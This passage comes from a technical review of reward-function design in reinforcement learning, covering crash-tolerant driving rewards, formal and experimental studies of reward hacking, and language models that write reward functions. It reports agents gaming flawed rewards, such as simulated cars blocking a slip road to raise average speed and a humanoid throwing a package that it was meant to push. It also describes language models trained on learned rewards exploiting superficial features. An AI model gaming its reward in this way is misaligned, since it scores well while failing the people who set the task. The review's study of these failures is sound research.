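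A good driver also crashes too rarely to learn much from the penalty. *CaRL* (2025), a paper on large-scale training for simulated driving, used 300 million samples in one simulator and 500 million in another. If a car covers one metre per sample, 500 million samples amount to 500,000 km. An agent that met the target of one crash per 500,000 km would crash about once over that distance, too rarely to confirm that it had met the target.

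Some designers instead keep the car moving by penalising stops. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a penalty for unnecessary stops with a large collision penalty, intended to outweigh every other aim. Penalising stops makes parking less attractive, but it also lets driving score higher than parking at higher crash rates. If staying parked loses 500 points in the 1 km example with a collision penalty of 1,500, the break-even point moves from one crash per 1.5 km to one per 0.83 km.

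### Driving rewards since the audit

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on newer driving papers or done a similar one for robots. Broader reviews suggest the old problems persist. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that driving rewards often define their aims inadequately and ignore the driving context, and calls for a framework to validate them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists distance from the lane centre among the most common terms, along with speed and collisions.

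Readers can spot-check the reward functions in recent papers that print their weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for completing a trip, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Suppose a car completes four trips in ten and hits a pedestrian on the other six. Leaving aside the terms for speed, progress and comfort, its average return is 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, while a parked car gets 0. This checks only the reward function, and the paper's method may limit risk in other ways, as its title suggests.

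*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision, another 5 for ending a run, and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applies at every step, three idle steps lose 10.5 points, slightly more than the 10 lost in a collision that ends the run, not counting an extra collision penalty that depends on acceleration.

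Other designers have moved away from plain sums. *CaRL* mainly rewards the share of the route that the car completes. A violation either ends the run or multiplies that reward by a factor below one. Agents trained better at large scale with this simpler reward than with a popular sum of shaped terms. But neither ending a run nor shrinking a positive reward can make the return negative, so unless the designer adds a separate penalty, a car that crashes halfway can't score lower than one that stays parked.

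*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies the reward for progress by factors for lane position, speed and comfort. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision sets the return for the whole stretch to −5, however much progress the car has made. Within one stretch, a crash therefore scores lower than standing still, but over a longer trip the car keeps the reward from earlier stretches. Without discounting, ten good stretches worth more than 0.5 points each, followed by a crash, still score higher than staying parked.

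Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the agent as an input, along with most of the other weights. They do this to fill the simulation with different kinds of drivers, some of them reckless. An agent with a collision weight of 0.1 and the maximum comfort weight of 0.01 loses 0.2 points for hitting another car at 10 m/s, as much as it loses for 20 steps of hard braking. Anyone who uses such a policy on a road has to choose these weights, so the third check applies to that choice.

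A few researchers have worked on how to check reward functions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier reward functions treated safety too simply and proposes a hierarchy of aims. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes combining the reward functions for all the aims in one formal model, which designers could verify before training an agent.

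Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use comparisons of drives to set the weights without the agent having to drive. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of reward terms. A program then invents runs by picking a total for each term at random within a plausible range. It offers pairs of runs that differ in at most two terms and that the weights still under consideration would rank differently. Each answer rules out the weights that don't give the preferred run the higher return.

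The researchers tested this on highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. The resulting reward functions agreed more closely with a known reward function than those a language model wrote directly. But the answers came from the known reward function or a language model, so the experiments don't show how well people can judge such imaginary runs.

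## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed sum

The checks in the last section compare only runs that somebody recorded or made up. A stronger learner can find runs that nobody thought of, so a reward function may work well for months and then fail when the agent improves.

Trial and error removes only the faults that an agent finds during tuning. If the designer later switches to a larger network or trains for ten times as long, the new agent may find others that did not show up in any earlier test.

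Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states that a metric stops being a good measure when it becomes a target for optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the metric is the proxy reward, the formula used to train the agent when it only approximates what the designer wants. Researchers call what the designer wants the true reward, and they call it reward hacking when the agent scores well on the proxy through behaviour the designer doesn't want. A designer can't use Goodhart's law to predict how much a given proxy can be optimised before it fails, or how bad the results will be after that.

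### Nine flawed rewards and stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how stronger optimisation affects flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars among human drivers, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined a true reward and at least one deliberately flawed proxy. They trained agents of different strength on the proxies and scored them on the true reward.

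A proxy can be flawed in three ways. It can measure the right things but weight them wrongly, use the wrong measure for something the designer cares about, or have the wrong scope, measuring the right thing in only part of the area or period that matters. The table lists all nine proxies and whether the true reward fell as agents grew more capable.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
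|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Checks speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises illness too little | Weight | No | – |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
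| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No | – |

The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agents could choose their actions, and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

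The clearest case is the traffic task with average speed as the proxy. Human drivers join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of the cars. The true reward depends on how long people's journeys take. When the agent has a larger neural network, its cars stop and block the slip road. A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows why this raises the average speed. If 40 cars on the motorway and 5 on the slip road all mix at 20 m/s, the average is 20 m/s. If the 5 cars stand still and the other 40 can drive at 30 m/s, the average is 40 × 30 / 45 = 26.7 m/s. The people on the slip road never arrive, but each stopped car counts as 0 m/s however long it waits, so the average doesn't fall any further.

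In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who plotted the true reward against network size and stopped just below the threshold would have had no reason to expect the drop at the next size up.

A proxy can fail like this even when it correlates positively with the true reward. The researchers measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across runs, once with agents from the start of training and once with fully trained ones. It was lower for the trained agents but usually still clearly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. The only negative correlation came from using average speed in place of journey time. A designer who finds that the two rewards agree on a batch of early runs has therefore learned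 little about what a better agent will do.

The researchers planted the flaws, so the five failures in nine are not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. In the table, three of the four wrong measures caused a fall, but only one of the four wrong weights did. With so few cases this may be chance, but it suggests that designers might do better to shift some of their effort from adjusting weights to choosing what the terms measure.

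Whether a fall in the true reward is bad depends on who wrote the true reward. In the pandemic task, the stronger agent imposes restrictions early, before hospitals fill up, and so keeps both severe illness and restrictions low. It loses points because the true reward includes a political penalty for strict rules while the public sees few signs of danger. Some people would prefer this agent. In the insulin task, the true reward counts the patient's total costs, while the proxy counts only the risk to health. Later researchers reversed these roles in the same simulator, treating health as the aim and concern for the price of insulin as the flaw. The experiment shows that two formulas which agree for weak agents can disagree for strong ones.

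Because thresholds are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies directly. Their detectors compare the actions of an unknown policy with those of a trusted policy, whose behaviour is acceptable, and flag the unknown policy if the difference is large. Different detectors did best on different tasks, and none was reliable on all of them, partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

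### When leaving something out costs everything

An experiment on one task can't show how much damage a flawed reward could do in others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward does unlimited damage.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources, so once those are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward function that includes only some of the attributes and always increases with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, and its reward rises to the highest possible value, or without limit if there is no maximum. Each attribute has a minimum value.

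If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the reward includes.

The paper's own example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but rewards only the first two, which are easier to measure. A version with two attributes is enough to see what happens. Suppose revenue a and well-being b compete for users' attention, and each extra point of either doubles the attention it takes up:

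2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 32

The person values the sum a + b, and the reward is a alone.

| Revenue (the reward) | Well-being | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 4.99 | −2.2 | 2.8 |
| 4.999 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

Up to a revenue of 4, the incomplete reward works as the designer hoped, and she might reasonably conclude that revenue is a good proxy for everything she wants. Beyond 4, more revenue leaves her worse off. At 4.9, a small gain in revenue reduces well-being by about 14 times as much, and at 4.99 by about 144 times as much. Revenue can reach 5 only if well-being gets no attention, so a weak optimiser might stop at 4.9. A strong one continues through the last hundredth of a point, where most of the damage happens.

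The second result generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation will take the person below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete reward of the kind described, provided that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns help to satisfy this condition. In the example, each further point of revenue is worth the same to the person but takes up twice as much attention as the one before, so the trade gets steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the condition fails, the person can find some incomplete reward that the robot can fully optimise without ruining her.

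Real tasks may not meet all of these premises. Many attributes can't fall very low. A lunar lander with a limit of 1,000 frames can waste only so much fuel, and if well-being in the example couldn't fall below 0, the total would never drop below about 5. Some attributes don't compete. A car that avoids collisions also tends to arrive, so a reward for arriving partly discourages collisions even without a term for them. The reward may also stop rising at some point. If the designer caps the reward for revenue at 4, the robot gains nothing by raising revenue further. And a learning algorithm may stop far short of the maximum, although this protects less as algorithms improve.

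The researchers propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain, but this requires the robot to protect things the designer never managed to list. The second is for the designer to watch the world and revise the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this is useless, because the robot might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before she can react. But if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough, she can always reward the attributes that currently give her the most value for the resources they use. In the example, she would reward revenue until it reaches 4 and then switch the robot off, which happens to give the best possible outcome. By combining the two remedies, she can in theory reach the best outcome with any number of attributes.

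This gives some support for repeatedly adjusting the weights, as long as designers continue after the agent is in use. The theorem's warning applies to a reward that is tuned under the conditions in the first rows of the table and then left alone.

### When one reward can safely stand in for another

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can find a simpler reward that never misleads an optimiser, however strong. They call two reward functions hackable if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the first function but a lower one under the second. If no such policies exist, raising the expected return under one reward can't lower it under the other.

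They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, its true reward is at least as high. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Equal weights are also a safe simplification if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. They fail if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

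Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot cleans the same rooms every day. Suppose a robot tosses a coin each morning and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Under the proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it earns an average of 0.5 a day, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing. Under the true reward, the coin-tossing robot still averages 0.5, but the kitchen robot earns 1. The proxy and the true reward rank the two robots in opposite order, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

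The main theorem states that if an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Doubling all the weights is therefore safe, and so is potential shaping when all runs start the same way. Simplifying the reward is unsafe if it changes how policies are ranked, unless the simplified reward gives every policy the same return.

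Suppose two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, and both are rescaled so that the best gets 10 and the worst 0. They will still rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless every policy gets the same return under both, because choosing randomly between the best and worst policies can produce any average return from 0 to 10. For example, suppose a third policy gets 6 under the true reward and 5 under the proxy. An agent that follows the best policy for the whole run with probability 0.55, and the worst one otherwise, averages 5.5 under both rewards. The proxy ranks this agent above the third policy, and the true reward ranks it below. The same construction works if the third policy's two returns differ by only a thousandth. This version of the argument needs an agent that remembers its first random choice, but Skalse and colleagues prove the result separately for policies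 that depend only on the current state.

The theorem still applies when only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward are considered, or only those that rarely act at random, because both sets contain enough mixtures. With a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random in a finite environment, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. But the designer would have to know the true reward to pick the right proxy.

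The theorem is so strict that it can't separate good proxies from bad ones. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a pair can be hackable whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. In the cleaning example, a robot trained on the proxy would clean the attic and the bedroom every day, and the owner would lose at most one clean room.

Skalse and colleagues raise much the same objection. Their definition counts a pair as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that no training run would find. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. They are more worried about simple behaviour that is good but earns little proxy reward. An agent may adopt it early in training, which makes the proxy look sound, and then abandon it as training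 continues.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If training reaches only some policies, a definition should take account of those. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a designer imagines typical behaviour and writes a reward that captures her aim for it. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for traffic flow as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic then usually means shorter journeys.

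Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A formula counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes formulas that were never reasonable. It also uses the base policy's true reward as the threshold for failure, because a designer whose agent falls below that level would have done better to use the base policy.

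It also helps reconcile two findings about the same proxy, average speed. Pan and colleagues found that it correlated negatively with the true reward across their agents' runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation under human-like driving. Laidlaw and colleagues also measured the correlation over single moments instead of whole runs, but a correlation always depends on whose behaviour it describes.

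The researchers then prove a limit on how much can go wrong. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. If the new policy keeps only half of what the base policy does, in the same proportions, χ² is 1. For a fifth it is 4, and for a hundredth it is 99. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee.

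Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base policy, and the new policy keeps only the situations with the highest proxy reward.

| Share of situations kept | Proxy gain | Deduction for departure | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Best fifth | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Best hundredth | 2.7 | 6.0 | −4.1 |

A mild departure from the base policy is sure to help, but an extreme one might do great harm even when the correlation under the base policy is high. The last row is a worst case, and the true reward may well rise there too, but the designer can no longer count on that and can't tell from the proxy alone whether it has.

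This suggests training the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. Developers of language models already do something similar, but they penalise only differences in the choice of action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the problem in longer tasks. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet over time move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore also penalise departures in the situations that the agent reaches. This may explain some of the trouble with the earlier detectors, which compared only actions.

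They tested both penalties on three of the tasks from the 2022 experiment. The table gives the median true reward of five training runs. Higher (closer to zero) is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| With penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 | −74,800 |
| With penalty on situations and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
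| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three tasks, confirming the earlier findings with different base policies and, for insulin, a different proxy. The penalty on situations and actions prevented the collapse every time. Training with it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin, but only 11% in the pandemic task. This may be because good pandemic policies differ a lot from the base policy, so the penalty discourages them as much as bad ones.

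The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each row of the table uses the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which one is best. The strength recommended in the theory depends on r, which she would also have to estimate. But the penalty on situations worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions, so a rough guess may be enough.

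The choice of base policy also matters. A human driver who never meets black ice gives the designer no evidence of how the proxy and the true reward compare on it. The penalty keeps the agent away from unfamiliar situations it could choose to avoid, but it can't protect the agent when its environment changes.

### What recent work adds

Recent papers have mostly proposed remedies and sharper definitions, and none seems to repeat the full comparison of weak and strong agents on hand-written rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the agent against the whole set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the proxy, because many different true rewards could have the same correlation with it. This should protect against more kinds of error, though an agent trained for every plausible reward will usually do less well on the true one.

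*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in proxy reward from one stage of training to the next as a warning sign if an independent measure of the task falls. It adds that this test misses some cases, since an agent may exploit a fault from the beginning or raise its proxy reward without making task performance worse. The paper also distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward that any policy could produce from the gap that a particular search finds. The theorem about unhackable rewards concerns what is possible, while the traffic experiment concerns what one algorithm found with a certain amount of training, and a different algorithm could find a larger gap or none.

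If the true reward rises at first and falls later, a designer could look for the peak and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that there is at most one such turning point when optimisation steadily shifts a language model towards outputs with higher proxy scores. That would make the search much easier, but it can't hold for every bounded true reward. Suppose outputs with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, respectively, and each higher score is much rarer than the one below it. With the right proportions, stronger optimisation moves most of the outputs from one score to the next, so the average true reward rises, falls and rises again. A single peak is more plausible if the true reward changes smoothly with the proxy score. Even then, someone has to measure the true reward to know when it has started to fall.

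The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models trained on learned rewards. At first, high scores reflect real quality, but strong optimisation then leads to outputs that were rare in the data used to learn the reward, where superficial features dominate the score. A hand-written reward isn't learned from data, but the designer tunes it by watching runs, so it can fail in much the same way on behaviour that was rare in those runs.

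The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has the same weakness. In the Lunar Lander study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to score their reward functions on 500 runs from agents at different stages of training on the true reward. That training gives agents no incentive to learn anything like blocking a slip road, so a high score is little evidence of what a strong agent would learn from a flawed reward.

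## What designers leave in the reward, and whether language models remove it

Some faults in a reward function are slips, such as a misplaced minus sign, that another designer would probably not repeat. Others depend on the designer's beliefs about how to do the task, her decisions about whose interests count and how much, and which faults she is able to notice. Published reward functions contain many beliefs about method, and researchers have measured some of what reviewers miss, but the claim that designers' own values set the weights rests mostly on argument.

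Since 2023, language models have taken over some of the work of writing reward functions. They could remove one designer's habits from a reward function, or they could repeat habits they learned from human text and code.

### Beliefs about how to do the task

A penalty for leaving the middle of the lane makes a belief about good driving part of the goal. Most of the driving papers in the audit contained such terms, so it is well established that these beliefs get into reward functions, but it is less clear how much harm they do. The rally cars that kept to the centre are one of the few cases where designers themselves linked a term to worse driving. For most of the other terms, Knox and colleagues argue from imagined scenes where the term would do harm. To measure the harm, someone would have to train agents with and without the term and compare them on a separate metric.

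Designers also pass beliefs on to each other, because many start from a reward that somebody else wrote. Some of these beliefs are about rewards in general, such as the one behind the experts' habit of scoring each state by how good it seems.

### Whose interests count, and at what rate

Suppose a car with one passenger reaches a crossing where three people are waiting. Stopping delays the passenger by ten seconds, and driving on delays each pedestrian by ten seconds. If a pedestrian's time counts w times as much as the passenger's, stopping is better when 3w is more than 1, or w is more than a third. If the reward has no term for pedestrians, w is zero, and the car drives on no matter how many people are waiting.

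Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in how a car drives, including taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, nearby residents and society. They expect the right weights to differ between manufacturers and regions, and even between trips by the same car. A passenger on the way to buy urgent medicine loses more from an early drop-off than one going to buy a snack. Designers could write a separate reward function for each context, or one that takes the context as an input. Either way, someone has to choose the weights, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects.

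They reach these conclusions by analysing the task, not by asking stakeholders which weights they would choose or comparing reward functions written by designers with different interests. Every weight implies a rate, as the tolerated crash rates showed, but that rate need not be anyone's opinion. The tiny collision penalty in the 2017 town reward more likely came from trial and error, a borrowed formula or a confusion about units than from a belief that a wreck hardly matters.

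Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money. A designer could base the amounts on what people would pay for each outcome, but richer people can pay more, so their interests would get extra weight unless the designer corrected for income.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed that a system's operators keep an up-to-date report of what the system optimises, which metrics and failures the designers considered, whose interests the system affects, and how the design has changed since deployment. An outsider could use such a report to question a weight, which is hard to do when a paper doesn't describe its reward function in full. The researchers gave worked examples but didn't test whether keeping a report leads anyone to design a different reward.

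### What a reviewer can't see

Designers mostly judge an agent by watching it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test of how much people can learn this way. Two raters watched 257 clips of simulated robots and rated, on a five-point scale, how fully each robot had done its task. The table compares their ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with scores the simulators calculated. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two.

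| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care of a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. A robot that scratches a patient's itch has to touch the right spot with suitable force, but at the camera's distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient. They saw an arm in a plausible position and gave it a higher mark than the simulator did. For the humanoids, the score rises with upright, forward movement but leaves out whether that movement is walking or crawling, and the raters thought much of it was neither.

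Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip. On 24 clips that both rated, their rankings had a correlation of 0.83, so they largely agreed about whether a robot had done its task. The figures for the harder tasks are rough. For example, the 95% interval for patient care runs from 0 to 0.76.

### Eureka and the human-written rewards

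Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka in 2023, and most later systems build on it. A language model receives the simulator's source code, minus its original reward function, and a description of the task. It writes a batch of reward functions in code. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each, and the program keeps the reward whose agent does best on the task metric. The model then receives a record of how each term's value changed during training and writes a revised batch. Human designers use the same trial and error, but in Eureka nobody watches the agent.

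Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured Eureka because it could train dozens of agents per task and choose among them by the task's metric, while the human-written reward stayed fixed.

The researchers also compared the values that the two kinds of reward give at each step. Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the generated reward worked better. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping can correlate weakly and still favour the same behaviour, so the weak correlations do not show that the model had abandoned human beliefs.

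*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a measure called EPIC distance, which removes the effect of potential shaping before comparing two rewards. If ρ is the correlation that remains, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

so it is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.7 for unrelated rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, rewards from Eureka and two other methods were about 0.2 from the human-written reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were 0.65 away. On the simple moving bodies, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, or correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.6.

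By this measure, generated rewards are much closer to human ones than the early correlations suggested, although the tasks and language models also differ between the two studies. Perhaps a simple task leaves room for only a few sensible designs. The model may also have seen the human-written reward before, because these simulators are public. The researchers acknowledge that task information may have leaked into the models. They compared the rewards only in states that a competent policy visits, so two rewards that match there could still differ in an unforeseen situation.

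### A racing reward without a metric

Eureka needs a task metric to choose among its candidate rewards, but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* works without one. The researchers asked a language model for a reward that would train an agent to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and the researchers trained an agent on each of those five. Other models compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and one of the researchers gave written feedback on the winner.

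The researchers ran this process ten times and compared the final agents with GT Sophy, the superhuman racing agent whose reward Sony's experts had refined over years. Three of the ten finished higher than Sophy on average, and all ten stayed within limits for collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the feedback instead of a researcher, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits, so the system still needed a person to say what was wrong. The limits also came from human design, because the researchers set them at the worst values among five Sophy agents.

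The researchers sorted the terms in 200 generated reward functions into categories. All 200 functions had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, much like Sophy's reward. But 55% also rewarded staying near the centre line, which is not among Sophy's listed terms. The researchers call this category "optimal path following", although a fast line through a bend usually leaves the centre. In these functions, the language model reintroduced the assumption that a car should stay near the centre, which had held back the rally cars and which the Sophy experts had left out.

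The generated rewards also differed mainly in their weights. When the researchers adjusted those weights to match the best generated reward, the average correlation with it came close to 1. This suggests that a weak reward could be repaired by retuning its weights. The researchers took the final rewards from two weak runs, adjusted the weights so that the rewards' values matched those of the best reward as closely as possible, and trained new agents. One agent improved, but the other gained places while colliding more, even though its reward now correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Two cases are too few to estimate how often retuning is enough, but they show that near-perfect correlation on recorded races doesn't guarantee equally good agents. One possible reason is that collisions take up few of the recorded steps, so an error in the reward for collisions barely lowers the correlation.

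The study also tested the models that served as judges. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents using only video and agreed with one another 79% of the time. The automated judge agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both video and driving data, and 63% of the time with video alone.

### A package that arrives the wrong way

Numbers can also fail to show how an agent does a task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package. The success test checks whether the package arrives, so the throw counted as a success, and Eureka's statistics did not distinguish it from a push.

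Their system, called RDA, uses a model that processes images and text to split the instruction into steps and write a reward term for each. After the agent trains, the model watches it, scores each step and describes what went wrong. In one run, the robot leaned on the package with its torso. The model gave the hand-contact step 0.5 out of 1 and rewrote the reward, multiplying the term for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If those values are 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, but the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the package. Changing the weights in a plain sum could not have had this effect.

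On four humanoid tasks, agents trained with RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the human-written rewards. RDA's agents completed 42% of attempts, slightly fewer than Eureka's, and those trained on the human-written rewards completed 8%. In a separate test on two tasks, Eureka, starting each round from the previous best agent, scored 0.35 for following instructions. Adding the analysis of the agent's behaviour raised the score to 0.82.

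GPT-4.1 produced these scores from videos, and GPT-5 designed the rewards. Two models from the same company may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ratings from people would be. Video is enough to tell a throw from a push but is less useful for judging whether the push is gentle.

RDA doesn't remove beliefs about method either, because the researchers put them in the instruction. For the humanoid tasks, they wrote the instructions themselves and required the robot to stand behind the package and maintain contact. The instruction may be a better place for such beliefs, since people who can't read reward code can read a sentence and object to it.

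People also choose the form of the reward. The prompts that Lee and colleagues published instruct the model to scale each term to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. The Gran Turismo prompts also specify a weighted sum. Language models might use that form without being instructed to, but these two systems can't show whether they would, because the prompts specified it in both.

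### Fourteen methods in one framework

Papers on automated reward design use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, so it is hard to tell which ideas help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, addresses this with a benchmark called BIRD. The researchers rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework, where methods that share a design choice also share the code for it. They compared six of the methods on 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. In each search, five of the methods trained 40 agents, eight in each of five rounds, while the sixth, CARD, trained four.

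REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines promising ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, but RDA beat it on the humanoids. No other method was consistently better than the rest, which suggests that some of the advantages reported in the original papers depended on their set-ups.

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, in up to three methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

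- letting the model see the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it gets
- judging each reward by whether its agent succeeds at the task
- evaluating the version of each agent that earned the most from its own reward, instead of the final version

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look helpful by luck with 95% intervals, so chance is unlikely to explain all four. None of the four concerns what a reward function should contain. Adding human advice on reward engineering to the prompt brought no clear benefit, and neither did reporting the value of each term, which is the main feedback in Eureka. With only nine tasks, small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

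Extra rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because later rounds mainly change the coefficients of a weighted sum. The EPIC distances fit that explanation, since the average distance from the human-written reward changed by at most 0.1 over five rounds for any method on either set of tasks. Of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Being closer to the human-written reward didn't predict a better score, so revision could improve agents without making their rewards more like the human one.

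In another test, Eureka was limited to 16 reward functions for each of ten robot-arm tasks. It wrote them either all at once or in smaller batches, revising between batches. The arrangement made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helped when the first drafts had not already solved the task.

The generated rewards rarely contained gross errors. While developing a new method, the researchers checked whether each candidate reward function gave a competent robot more reward than one acting at random, and none of about 600 candidates failed. This test is easy to pass, however. A driving reward that ranks crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked could still pass, because a competent driver would earn more than a random one.

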